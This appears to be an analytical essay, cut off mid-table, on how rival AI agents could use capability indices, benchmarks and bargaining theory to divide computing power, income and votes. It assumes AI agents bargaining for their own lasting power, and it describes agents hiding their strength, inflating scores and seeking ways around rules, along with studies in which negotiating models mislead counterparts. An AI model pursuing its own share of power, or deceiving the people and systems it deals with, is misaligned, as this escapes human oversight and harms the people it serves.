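# Measuring and Verifying AI Capability to Set Shares of Power Among Rival Agents

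## Why shares tied to strength need more than each side's word

A capability index is an agreed measure of how strong each party to a deal is, which the parties use to set their shares of whatever the deal divides. Oil exporters have tried something similar with production quotas, and rival AI agents might try it too. An agent here means an AI system, or a bloc of AI systems acting as one, that bargains for its own goals or for those of whoever it works for. A few such agents might have to divide computing power, income or votes on a joint body, with nobody above them to enforce the result. Tying each agent's share to its measured strength is meant to leave none of them with much to gain by breaking the agreement.

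No AI agents are known to have run an agreement of this kind, so the available evidence comes from bargaining theory, research on testing AI systems, and human agreements that linked shares to strength.

Rival agents can't set their shares of power just by telling each other how strong they are, even though each presumably knows a good deal about its own strength. If they could, most of the work of building an index would be unnecessary. Bargaining theory gives fairly precise reasons why self-reports fail, and from those reasons we can work out what an index would have to add.

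### Why rivals would tie shares to strength

Suppose two agents, A and B, divide 100 units of a resource each period. A has strength 60 and B has strength 40, meaning that a conflict between them would permanently fix a 60/40 division. Each side would also lose 5 units per period to the conflict, so without an agreement A would get 55 per period and B would get 35. These amounts are their disagreement payoffs. A has no reason to accept less than 55. B has no reason to accept less than 35, so A cannot hope for more than 65. Any split that gives A between 55 and 65 is better for both than conflict.

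An even split may look fair, but it gives A 50 when conflict would bring 55. A 60/40 split holds, though only because the strengths happen to be 60 and 40. Had they been 70 and 30, A's floor would be 65, and A would do better by leaving a 60/40 agreement than by staying in it. This is the case for an index. With these costs, a rule that gives each agent a share equal to its strength leaves both of them 5 units better off than conflict would, whatever the strengths are. (Strengths that move during the life of an agreement bring a further problem, which belongs with the updating of the index.)

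The losses from conflict matter as much as the strengths. If each side lost 15 units to conflict, the workable range for A would run from 45 to 75, and the even split would still fall within it. So an index is useful mainly where the losses from conflict are small compared with the differences in strength.

The example has the same structure as one in a classic of international relations theory, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), which considers two states, the first of which would win a war with probability p. If war costs them c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of the stake, both prefer any settlement that gives the first state a share between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. In Fearon's illustration, two players divide $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split from 31/69 to 69/31.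 Fearon's winner takes everything, whereas conflict between A and B leads to a fixed division, but the two are equivalent for agents that care only about the average outcome.

The result requires that the parties can divide the stake finely and do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. Income and computing power are easy to divide. Votes may be harder to divide finely, though Fearon points out that side payments or lotteries can make up the difference. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses the same reasoning to argue that two states competing to build superintelligent AI would both do better to split the stakes roughly in proportion to their military strength than to fight over them.

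### Why announcements of strength carry so little information

If a better deal than war always exists, it is puzzling that wars happen. Fearon argues that only two mechanisms can explain this for fully rational states. One is that states cannot always commit to keeping a bargain. The other, which matters here, is that states have private information about their capabilities and resolve, which their rivals cannot observe, and they have reasons to misstate it.

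Private information could wreck the agreement between A and B. Suppose B has secretly improved and the true strengths are 50 and 50, so B's disagreement payoff is now 45. A still believes they are 60 and 40 and offers B 40 units. When B refuses, A assumes B is bluffing. The two then fight, although any split giving A between 45 and 55 units would have been better for both.

Fearon stresses that ignorance alone cannot explain the failure, because both sides would gain by sharing what they know. B cannot settle the matter just by telling A its strength, because B would like A to believe it is 50 whether or not that is true. If B's real strength were 40, a successful lie could be worth as much as 10 units to B in every period. A knows this, so it discounts B's claim.

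Fearon shows this formally in a small model in which one state makes a demand and the other either gives in or fights. Even if the second state can make an announcement beforehand, with no penalty for lying, the first state makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war doesn't change. This result leaves aside equilibria in which the first state picks its demand at random. If the demand did depend on the announcement, every version of the second state, weak or strong, would announce whatever brought the mildest demand, so the first state would learn nothing from it.

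Costly signals can be more informative than a side's word. To be informative, a signal must be burdensome or risky enough that a weaker party would not want to send it, and mobilising troops may qualify. But some of these signals work because they create a real danger of war, so sending them can raise the risk they were supposed to remove.

A side may also have reasons to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan had far better intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved over the previous decade. If the Russians had known this too, they might have conceded more over Korea and Manchuria. In Fearon's account, Japan could not safely reveal the information and could not have made the Russians believe it. A military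 secret tends to lose its value once the enemy has it, so a strong party is often most reluctant to show the evidence that would settle an argument about its strength.

Private information does not make conflict certain. *War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads. That seems right, but in a long-lived agreement, even a small chance of breakdown at each renegotiation adds up.

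### A limit on rules that always reach agreement

Fearon's model has one simple bargaining procedure. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (Van Damme and Lang, 2024) proves that even a more sophisticated procedure, such as one with several rounds, a mediator or a good formula, can do very little to get both sides to tell the truth.

They can make claims about all bargaining procedures at once because of a standard result called the revelation principle. Whatever outcome a procedure leads to in equilibrium, a simpler rule can reproduce it: each side reports its private information, the rule turns the reports into an outcome, and neither side can gain by lying. Economists call this an incentive-compatible mechanism. An index based on members' own reports is, or is intended to be, a mechanism of this kind.

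The theorem assumes two parties and the following conditions.

- Both sides know what every possible agreement is worth to each of them. The only private information is each side's own disagreement payoff.
- Both sides know that agreement is better than disagreement. Whatever the two disagreement payoffs turn out to be, some agreement (or lottery over agreements) beats them both. Neither side would accept the other's favourite outcome, so they do have to compromise.
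- The frontier is linear. Among agreements that waste nothing, what one side gives up always converts into gains for the other at the same rate. Dividing 100 units between agents that value every unit alike fits this condition.
- The beliefs have full support, meaning that every combination of possible disagreement payoffs has some chance of being the true one.

Under these conditions, if an incentive-compatible mechanism always reaches an efficient agreement, each side's expected payoff cannot depend on its disagreement payoff, which is what that side would get without a deal.

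The proof is short when the two disagreement payoffs are statistically independent. Let t be A's true disagreement payoff and r the one it reports. A's expected payoff is

U(r | t) = q(r) · t + S(r),

where q(r) is the chance that the talks end in disagreement after report r, and S(r) is what A can expect from the cases that end in agreement. Because of independence, A's true payoff t tells it nothing about B's report, so q and S depend only on what A says. Now suppose the rule always reaches agreement. Then q(r) is zero, the first term vanishes, and A's payoff is just S(r), which does not involve t at all. If any report had a higher S than the others, A would send that report whatever the truth was. Honesty can be optimal for every possible A only if S is the same for every report. This version of the argument works for a frontier of any shape and for any number of parties.

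In this model, strong and weak agents differ only in how they would fare without a deal. If there is always a deal, that difference never affects anyone's payoff, so the rule cannot distinguish them.

Let B's disagreement payoff be 35, as before, and let A's be either 55 or 45, because A would lose either 5 or 15 units through conflict and only A knows which. Suppose the parties want A to get 62 units if it reports 55, and 57 if it reports 45. If they always agree, an A whose true figure is 45 will report 55 and gain 5 units. To prevent this, the higher claim has to lead to conflict some of the time. If the chance of conflict is q, the bluffer expects 62 − 17q units, which falls to the 57 it would get honestly only when q reaches 5/17, or about 29%. An honest A whose true figure is 55 still comes out ahead, with roughly 60 units on average, but it faces a 29% chance of permanent conflict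 for a share only 5 units larger.

An index based on unverified claims must therefore either ignore the claims or sometimes end in disagreement. Ignoring them works in this example, though the resulting share doesn't track A's private strength. A flat 60 units for A leaves both sides better off than conflict whether A's figure is 55 or 45, and nobody has to reveal anything.

The harder part of the theorem concerns disagreement payoffs that are linked. This is the natural case for rivals, because if A would do well out of a conflict then B probably would not, and B may have some idea of this. Van Damme and Lang show that a good rule cannot exploit this link, although they had expected that it could, since B could often tell that A's claim was true. Their proof treats the reports as moves in a game in which the two payoffs always add up to the same total. Each side in such a game has a value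 that it can secure whatever the other does. No version of A can expect less than A's value, because it could always switch to the moves that secure it. No version can expect more either, because A's average would then be above its value and B's below, and B would have done better by switching to the moves that secure its own value. So every version of A expects exactly the same amount.

The theorem does not cover every case. If each side knew the other's payoff exactly, a rule could impose disagreement whenever their reports clashed, and honest agents would never trigger it. But agents that know each other this well hardly need an index. Responsive rules can also exist when three or more parties have correlated payoffs, or when the frontier is not linear and each side has at least three possible payoffs, though Van Damme and Lang's examples look rather contrived. Tolerating a small risk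 of disagreement helps only a little. In the example above, a 1% risk of conflict after the higher claim would support a difference of only about 0.12 units in A's share.

Renegotiation also undermines the use of disagreement to tell strong agents from bluffers. Once the rule requires conflict, both sides can see that a deal would be better, so they have good reason to renegotiate. If a bluffer expects this, the threat of conflict no longer deters it. Van Damme and Lang think this counts decisively against rules that sometimes end in disagreement. Agents that could bind themselves to carry out a pointless conflict would escape the objection, but they would sometimes have to fight one.

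The theorem is a particular problem for one natural idea of fairness, that both sides should gain equally from a deal. In the running example, the 60/40 split does this by giving each agent 5 units more than its disagreement payoff. Van Damme and Lang show that when disagreement payoffs are private and independent, a rule that tries to equalise expected gains must end in disagreement in every case, except possibly when both sides have their lowest possible disagreement payoffs. Books on negotiation tell readers to improve their alternative to a deal because a better alternative brings better terms, but this assumes that the other side can see the alternative.

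Shares can depend freely on anything both sides can observe, because the theorem does not apply to it. Any workable index therefore depends heavily on verification, which a later section covers.

### Why hidden strength is harder to settle than hidden costs

In van Damme and Lang's model, each side knows its own disagreement payoff. When strength is hidden, it may not, because if A is secretly stronger than it looks, B would do worse in a conflict than B thinks. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, study this case and compare it with uncertainty about the costs of conflict. Like van Damme and Lang, they cover every bargaining procedure. They require agreements to be voluntary, so either side can reject a settlement and fight if it expects to do better that way, given what it has learned in the talks.

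Hidden costs of conflict are fairly harmless. If everyone knows that A would get 60 from a conflict before costs, an arbitrator can propose 60/40, and both sides will accept however much conflict would hurt them. The drawback is that every procedure that guarantees peace has to ignore the hidden costs. If those costs might be as low as zero, each side's expected settlement must equal its publicly known odds.

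Hidden strength is different, because a single settlement may not be able to satisfy everyone. Suppose the costs of conflict are again 5 units each, which both sides know, and the public estimate of strength is 60/40. Suppose each agent also has some hidden ability, independent of the other's and zero on average, that could shift the outcome of a conflict by up to x units either way. The strongest possible A expects 60 + x − 5 from fighting, and the strongest possible B expects 40 + x − 5. A procedure that always avoids conflict cannot distinguish strong agents from weak ones, so it has to give every version of an agent what the strongest would insist on. These two amounts add up to 90 + 2x, which fits within the 100 units available only if x is at most 5. If x is 10, the strongest A needs 65 and the strongest B needs 45, for a total of 110. No procedure can then guarantee agreement, even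 though for any actual pair of strengths there is a deal that both would prefer to fighting.

Fey and Ramsay's general condition has the same form. Its threshold is the sum of the two sides' chances of winning, each as the strongest version of that side expects against a typical opponent, minus one. If the combined costs of war, as a fraction of the stake, reach this threshold, at least one procedure with voluntary agreements is always peaceful; below it, none is. Even when such a procedure exists, the one the parties actually use may not be always peaceful. In one standard take-it-or-leave-it model with uniform beliefs, peace requires costs twice as high as the threshold. A third party could also close the gap with a subsidy, which would have to be at least 10 units per period when x = 10.

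The result depends on the right to walk away, and Fey and Ramsay note that the conclusions change if war requires the consent of both sides. But their proof needs only the payoff that the strongest agent expects given its own strength. A binding promise would therefore not help if each agent already knew its own strength when it signed, though it might help if they signed before either of them knew.

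A split can be safe even if the members don't know each other's strength exactly. In the running example, a flat 60/40 split is safe once the hidden part of each side's strength is down to about 5 units. The less the members would lose by fighting, the more precise the index has to be.

### How language models bargain with private information

These theorems describe agents that lie whenever lying benefits them. Actual AI systems may not behave that way. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In each one, a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment. The buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. They took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

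In the core set of 2,160 negotiations, where each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself, 98.9% ended in agreement. The models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium, and payoffs shrank with every round. The models captured 95.4% of the available surplus before this discounting and 66.2% after it, a loss of 33.8%. Liang and Xu summarize the loss from delay as 21–34%, depending on how patient the agents are. Because they set the discount rates in the prompts, they treat the figure as a stress test, not an estimate of losses from delay in practice.

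Outright deception was rare. Another language model classified the buyers' messages. On average, high-demand buyers posed as low-demand buyers, the lie they would benefit from, in 4.0% of their messages, while low-demand buyers were deceptive in 1.4% of theirs. Both types kept quiet about their demand much more often, in a little under half of their messages.

This is mildly encouraging, but it has little bearing on an index of strength, because the hidden fact was demand. Everyone knew that every agent's payoff from disagreement was zero, so no agent could mislead the others about it.

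*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) comes closer. Its buyers and sellers haggled over groceries, and each side might not know the price the other could get on the open market, which is in effect the other's disagreement payoff. A deal was always better than no deal, as in van Damme and Lang's model, and the five models tested reached one in at least 97.5% of negotiations under every condition. When only one side knew both prices, a judge model scored that side's honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means withholding information without lying, so the informed side usually misled the other. It gained nothing by this, since the uninformed side took more than half of the surplus, the opposite of what theory predicts.

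Deals that would profit both sides sometimes fail. In one negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), between models that knew very little about each other's figures, a seller with a cost of 22.4 rejected a final price of 26. The trade would have earned the seller 3.6 and the buyer 0.6. We can't infer from one transcript how often this happens.

The deal rates were probably high partly because the models were not very good at exploiting what they knew, which may change. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models for bargaining profit, the models got better deals but became less honest, and two sides trained together achieved less total surplus than the untrained models had. Agents bargaining over a lasting share of power would have strong reasons to become better bargainers, so the theorems seem a safer guide for them than the deal rates.

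## Choosing what to measure

If members can't rely on each other's word, they need something they can measure. The index has to predict each member's disagreement payoff, which is what that member could get without the agreement.

An AI agent's prospects in a conflict depend partly on its ability, but also on how many copies of itself it can run, who controls its chips and electricity, and how much damage its rivals could do to it. An agent with outstanding test scores that runs on rented machines might do worse than a less able agent with its own data centres, because the owner of the machines could switch it off. General test scores are therefore only indirect evidence of how well an agent would do in a conflict. No past conflicts between AI agents are known, so nobody can use them to check how good this evidence is.

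### Compute, tests and real work

Compute, the amount of calculation an agent can do, is the easiest thing to count, and more of it makes an agent stronger by letting it run more copies at once. But it is a poor guide to how good each copy is. In a table from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, xAI's Grok 4 has almost eight times the estimated training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5 but a slightly lower score on the group's capability index (147 against 150), though both compute estimates are speculative. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out about half a year after Grok 4 and scored 148 with roughly 1/86 of its estimated compute. Chips are also hard to compare. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that new hardware can run models faster by much more than its raw speed suggests. Compute probably belongs in an index, but only alongside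 some measure of what the agent does with it.

Tests are easy to repeat, and every member can take them under the same conditions. But most test tasks are better defined than real ones, with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check.

Results in real work come closer to what an agent could earn by itself, but they are slow to collect and usually cover only a few tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, to see whether they could replace its staff. The verdict was "not yet". With 11 tasks, a single success or failure moves a pass rate by 9 percentage points, which is a lot if shares of power depend on it. Such trials also don't test whether an agent could keep its income in a conflict.

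### How many tests become one number

The obvious way to combine tests is to average the scores. This misleads when the tests differ in difficulty, and it breaks down when members have taken different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out an alternative, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

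expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, or how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only a table of each model's score on each test.

For example, the tests WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult (D = 145.4), but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, it should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

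Under the formula, the apparent gap between two members can depend heavily on the difficulty of the test. Bogaart and colleagues report that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. This 5-point gap would hardly show on ARC-AGI, where the formula predicts that both models score above 99%. On an equally steep test with a difficulty halfway between the two models' ECI scores, they should score about 63% and 37%. A member that could choose the difficulty of the tests could therefore make a rival look equal or much weaker. The ECI largely removes this problem by estimating difficulty from the results.

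The ECI has no maximum, so models don't reach a ceiling on it as they do on single tests, at least while someone keeps adding harder tests. Epoch AI set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the scale has no natural zero, differences between scores are meaningful but ratios aren't, so the scores can't show that Fable 5.2 is 3% more capable than Astra.

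The scores are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's earlier table, Claude Fable 5 had a score of 161, with a range from 158 to 169. Since November, a new version of the method has also given the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues put it at 72% for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. Old scores can also change, because every new result changes the whole fit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a score of 149.6 in the earlier table and has 152 on Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, a shift about half as large as the current gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra. Technical choices also matter, such as how to treat perfect scores, which the formula can't accept as they are (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*).

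The ECI's omissions may be more troubling for rivals. It needs scores between 0 and 1, so it excludes ratings based on head-to-head contests, though contests between members might be the closest thing to a test of how they would fare in a conflict. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their field. An agent that was mediocre at most things but excellent at breaking into computers could have a low ECI and a high disagreement payoff. Epoch AI calculates a separate index for cyber skills, which suggests one way to deal with this.

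### Whether one number is enough

The main argument for a single index is that scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined this on 12 tests and 96 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. By standard statistical rules, only one underlying factor was worth keeping. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the tests shared.

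Zhu then withheld one test at a time and tried to predict its results from the others. For the four tests meant to resemble paid professional or agentic work, three factors predicted better than one. The gain was small, about 4% of the variance in scores, and one factor predicted better with a different family of prediction methods. Still, the most accurate method did better with several factors, so a single index probably loses some information about economic performance.

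Zhu also found that a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, and that adjusting for dates cut that factor's share by 14.9 percentage points. Much of the difference between models' scores on a general index therefore reflects how new they are. Rivals in an agreement would presumably all use fairly current systems, so the differences between those systems would depend more on particular strengths, which a single number measures less well.

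### Time horizons

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research non-profit METR, measures capability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the model should have a 50% chance of succeeding. GPT-5's is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

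METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and a and b are numbers fitted for each model. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b).

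An agent with a four-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as strong as one with a two-hour horizon, even though hours have a natural zero. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A share rule that rewarded each doubling equally would give too large a share for progress between about 2 and 30 minutes.

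METR also warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so they can't at present rank the strongest agents. It added that warning in May 2026, along with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on its chart. Time horizons also don't cover most kinds of work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result.

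### What a budget does to a score

A model's score on a test depends on how much computation it may use. On the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, GPT-6 Astra scores 43 at low effort and 57 at maximum effort. When METR tests a model, it has to choose the software that gives the model its tools and check that the model had a large enough budget to finish its work.

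At maximum effort, Astra's score equalled that of Claude Fable 5.1, but Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost per task at $3.26 for Astra and $7.63 for Fable 5.1. An index that counted only the score would rate the two equally. One that counted how many tasks of this quality a dollar buys would give Astra about 70% of the combined total. One that held Astra to low effort and left Fable 5.1's setting unchanged would give Astra 43%. None of these is obviously the correct comparison. Members might care most about peak performance in a short crisis and about cost in a long rivalry. The costs also depend on developers' prices, and an agent with its own chips would face different costs.

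Rivals would also need to agree on what counts as a member's own work. Claude Fable 5 refuses some questions and can pass them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8's answers counted, but dropped significantly when refusals counted as failures or the two models were measured separately. If a member is a bloc of systems, counting all their answers seems right. A rival might reply that refusals show what the member will actually do, but an agent fighting for its share might not refuse.

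### Two models, different tests

The choice of test can change how far one model appears to lead another. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives results on the Remote Labor Index, which sets AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do and counts a project as a success if the result is at least as good as the professional's. Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of projects and Astra on about 21%. Their scores on the Artificial Analysis index are closer, at 65 for Fable 5.2 and 57 for Astra. The table also includes Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work in which an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria.

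| Measure | Claude model | Its score | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's part of the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Fable 5.2 | 65 | 57 | 53% |
| Remote Labor Index | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 21% | 66% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Fable 5.1 | 57 | 57 | 50% |
| Tax work (Surge AI) | Fable 5.1 | 9.6% | 4.8% | 67% |

The choice between the first two measures moves Fable 5.2's part by 13 percentage points. In the running example, where conflict costs each side 5 units, the whole range of acceptable splits is only 10 units wide. (The comparison assumes that both scores come from the same version of the Artificial Analysis index, which seems to have changed during 2026, since Fable 5 had scored 64.9 before Fable 5.1 scored 57.)

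The Remote Labor Index may simply be a harder test of the same general ability, so its results don't show that Fable 5.2 is twice as good at real work. By the ECI formula, a test with a difficulty of about 176 and a slope of just under 0.2 would turn the 5-point gap between the models into scores of 41% and 21%. If the index is such a test, the members would be arguing about how to convert scores into shares, and they might not disagree about strength.

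The tax results seem to reflect different strengths in the two models. Difficulty can't explain them, because Fable 5.1 is no stronger than Astra on either general index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports the same pattern on the ECI, where Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The 99% odds in Astra's favour describe only the two models' positions on Epoch AI's general scale, so a member whose future depended on software could reasonably reject them as a measure of its strength.

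### Whether general capability wins bargains

Without an overall agreement, agents would still trade and bargain, so part of an agent's disagreement payoff is what it can extract from weaker agents. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had more than 30 models play over 5,000 negotiation games, and measured general capability mainly by ratings from LMArena, where people compare models' answers. More capable agents increased the total gains but also took more from weaker counterparts, and play turned from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models.

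This supports the use of a general index, with some reservations. The link depended on the game, and gaps in capability affected treaty negotiations less than they affected dividing items or deciding on a shared budget. Giving a model more computation to think with did not reliably improve its bargaining, although more effort raised Astra's test score by 14 points. An index based on testing every member at maximum effort might therefore overstate some members' bargaining power.

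*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Across five games, including an auction and a contest over how to spread forces among several battlefields, larger models were not reliably better, and a model that did well in one game might do poorly in another. The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because a larger model is not necessarily more capable. Both used games with fixed rules, whereas an agent in a real conflict could look for ways around the rules. A general score is probably some evidence of what an agent can extract, but a careful rival would also ask for contests.

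### Bargaining over the weights

Once members have several tests, they need to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose A scores 80, 40 and 60 on three tests and B scores 50, 70 and 60. With 60% of the weight on the first test and 20% on each of the others, A's combined score is 68 and B's is 56, so A has 54.8% of the total. If the second test gets the 60% instead, A scores 52 and B scores 64, and A's share falls to 44.8% even though neither agent has changed. A will argue for giving the first test more weight and B for the second, and both will probably have reasonable arguments.

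Weights that both sides regard as a fair compromise can still produce an agreement that one of them wants to break. Equal weights give both agents a score of 60 and therefore an even split, which A would reject in the running example because conflict would bring it a share of 55. With the third test's weight held at 20%, A's share reaches 55 only if the first test carries at least 61% of the weight.

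In principle, the right weights are those that best predict disagreement payoffs. Statisticians could estimate them if they had a record of conflicts between AI agents. The ECI sets its weights from data, without negotiation, and gives more weight to the tests that carry the most information, but that information is about general capability, not conflict. Members would also still have to agree on which tests to include. If most were mathematics tests, the common scale would presumably give more weight to mathematical ability, and Astra's side would have little reason to object.

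Governments have faced the same difficulty. When the United States Treasury was planning the International Monetary Fund in 1943, it needed a formula for quotas, which would determine how much each country paid in, how much it could borrow and how many votes it had. Raymond Mikesell, the economist who wrote the formula, recalls in *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994) that his superior, Harry Dexter White, told him both which data to use and what quotas the formula should produce. The United States was to get about $2.9 billion and Britain about half of that, with the Soviet Union just behind Britain and China fourth. Mikesell tried dozens of combinations before he found one that came close. It added 2% of national income, 5% of gold and dollar holdings, 10% of average imports and 10% of the largest variation in exports, then raised the total by the ratio of exports to national income.

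At the Bretton Woods conference in 1944, Mikesell explained the factors to the delegates without revealing the formula. He thought they could tell that the process was more political than scientific. The Fund was founded all the same, so a formula fitted to a bargain may still be useful, since it can put a political ranking in a form that governments can defend at home. But such a formula records what the strongest parties wanted at the time, and there is no particular reason to expect it to track their strength afterwards.

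At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the parties argued more openly about what to count. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed to limit navies in proportion to their existing strength, measured by the tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships. The American side wanted to count unfinished ships according to how much of the work was done, which suited the United States because it had fifteen capital ships under construction. The American delegation's official report of 1922 records the objection that a ship was not a ship until it was complete and ready to fight. This objection suited Japan, which wanted 70% of the American tonnage rather than the 60% that Hughes offered.

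The Americans had listed one battleship, the *Mutsu*, for scrapping as unfinished, but Japan insisted that it was complete. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and in return the United States finished two more ships and Britain gained the right to build two new ones. Japan accepted 60% in return for a promise that the powers would not build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. So the parties agreed on a measure, but they needed concessions outside it to do so. The treaty set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, which were smaller, and the navies went on to compete in those. Rival agents might likewise put their effort into whatever an index leaves out.

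### Choosing weights before anyone knows the scores

Members might agree more easily if they chose the weights before they knew their scores. Suppose an agent knows that one member will have A's results and the other B's, but thinks it has an equal chance of being either one. If the first test gets the 60% weight, the agent expects the average of 54.8 and 45.2, which is 50. If the second test does, the agent expects the average of 44.8 and 55.2, which is also 50. It has no reason to favour either test, so it may as well support the weights that make conflict least likely.

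This advantage disappears quickly as agents learn to guess which one they are. An agent that thinks it has a chance p of being A expects to lose about 10 × (2p − 1) units if the weight moves from the first test to the second. At p = 0.6 that is 2 units, which it might give up to avoid a quarrel. At p = 0.9 it is 8 units, so the agents are again arguing over nearly the full 10.

AI agents could probably guess rather well which weights would favor them. Weights matter only to the extent that members are good at different things, and published results already show many of these differences. On Surge AI's tax test, the three best models all come from Anthropic, so a developer's strengths can extend across several of its models. Results on tests that nobody has written yet would be harder to predict, but a member would still have a good idea of whether it wanted more weight on mathematics or on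 software. Members could also sign very early, before the systems that will take the tests exist, but each would then have time to train its systems for the most heavily weighted tests, which is one way of inflating a score.

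## Turning scores into shares

Once members have agreed on what to measure, they need a share rule, the formula that turns index scores into shares. The rule determines how much a member gains from one more point, and so how hard the member will work to get that point, whether honestly or by cheating.

### The ratio rule

The simplest rule gives A the fraction a/(a + b) of the total, where a and b are the two members' scores. In the running example, scores of 60 and 40 give A 60 of the 100 units. If A claims a score of 70 and B accepts it, A's fraction becomes 70/110. A then gets 63.6 units, gaining 3.6 units per period at B's expense.

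The slope of the rule is the gain from one extra point. For A it is 100b/(a + b)², or 0.4 units at honest scores, and for B it is 100a/(a + b)², or 0.6 units. The weaker member therefore gains more from each extra point, but either member gains about 0.24 units by raising its own score by 1%. If both raise their scores by the same percentage, the shares don't change, and both have wasted the resources they used to raise them.

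The ratio rule also makes it important to decide who counts as a member. An agent that scores 60 and enrols as two copies, each scoring 60, would collect 120/160 of the total, or 75 units. This doesn't happen with measures that add up, such as computing power, because splitting a stock of chips in two doesn't create more chips. With test scores, the members would have to treat all of an agent's copies as one bloc.

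### Scores without a natural zero

The ratio rule suits computing power, but many capability scores have no natural zero. Elo ratings, which come from chess and estimate strength from head-to-head results, have an arbitrary starting point. If A is rated 1600 and B 1500, the ratio rule gives A 51.6%. If the scale's designers had started everyone 1,000 points lower, the ratings would be 600 and 500 and A would get 54.5%, even though the agents would be the same.

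The same problem affects scores from item response theory, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 and GPT-6 Astra scores 169, so the ratio rule would give Claude a 50.7% share. If every score were 160 points lower, Claude's share would be 14/23, or 61%.

The alternative is to use the difference between the scores, which doesn't depend on where the scale starts. For Elo ratings, the usual formula is

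A's share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is A's lead. A 100-point lead gives A about 64%, whether the ratings are 1600 and 1500 or 600 and 500. This is also the average result the Elo system predicts for A against B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. A 60/40 split corresponds to a lead of about 70 points.

Members would still have to decide how much each point of difference in score should count. With Elo, the results of the games determine this, and the answer would be a good one if the games resembled a real conflict. Item response scores don't determine it. The general formula for a member's share is 1/(1 + e^(−kd)), where d is its lead in points, and someone has to choose k. With its 5-point lead, Fable 5.2 would get 56% if k were 0.05 and 73% if k were 0.2. The stronger member will want a high k, so the rivals are back to bargaining over the split itself unless they can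 find evidence on how differences in score affect the outcome of conflicts.

### Steps, caps and damping

The members can change the reward for extra points by changing the rule that turns scores into shares. The table shows what A would gain under several rules by raising its recorded score from 60 to 70 while B stays at 40.

| Rule | A's units at 60 | A's units at 70 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio rule | 60 | 63.6 | 3.6 |
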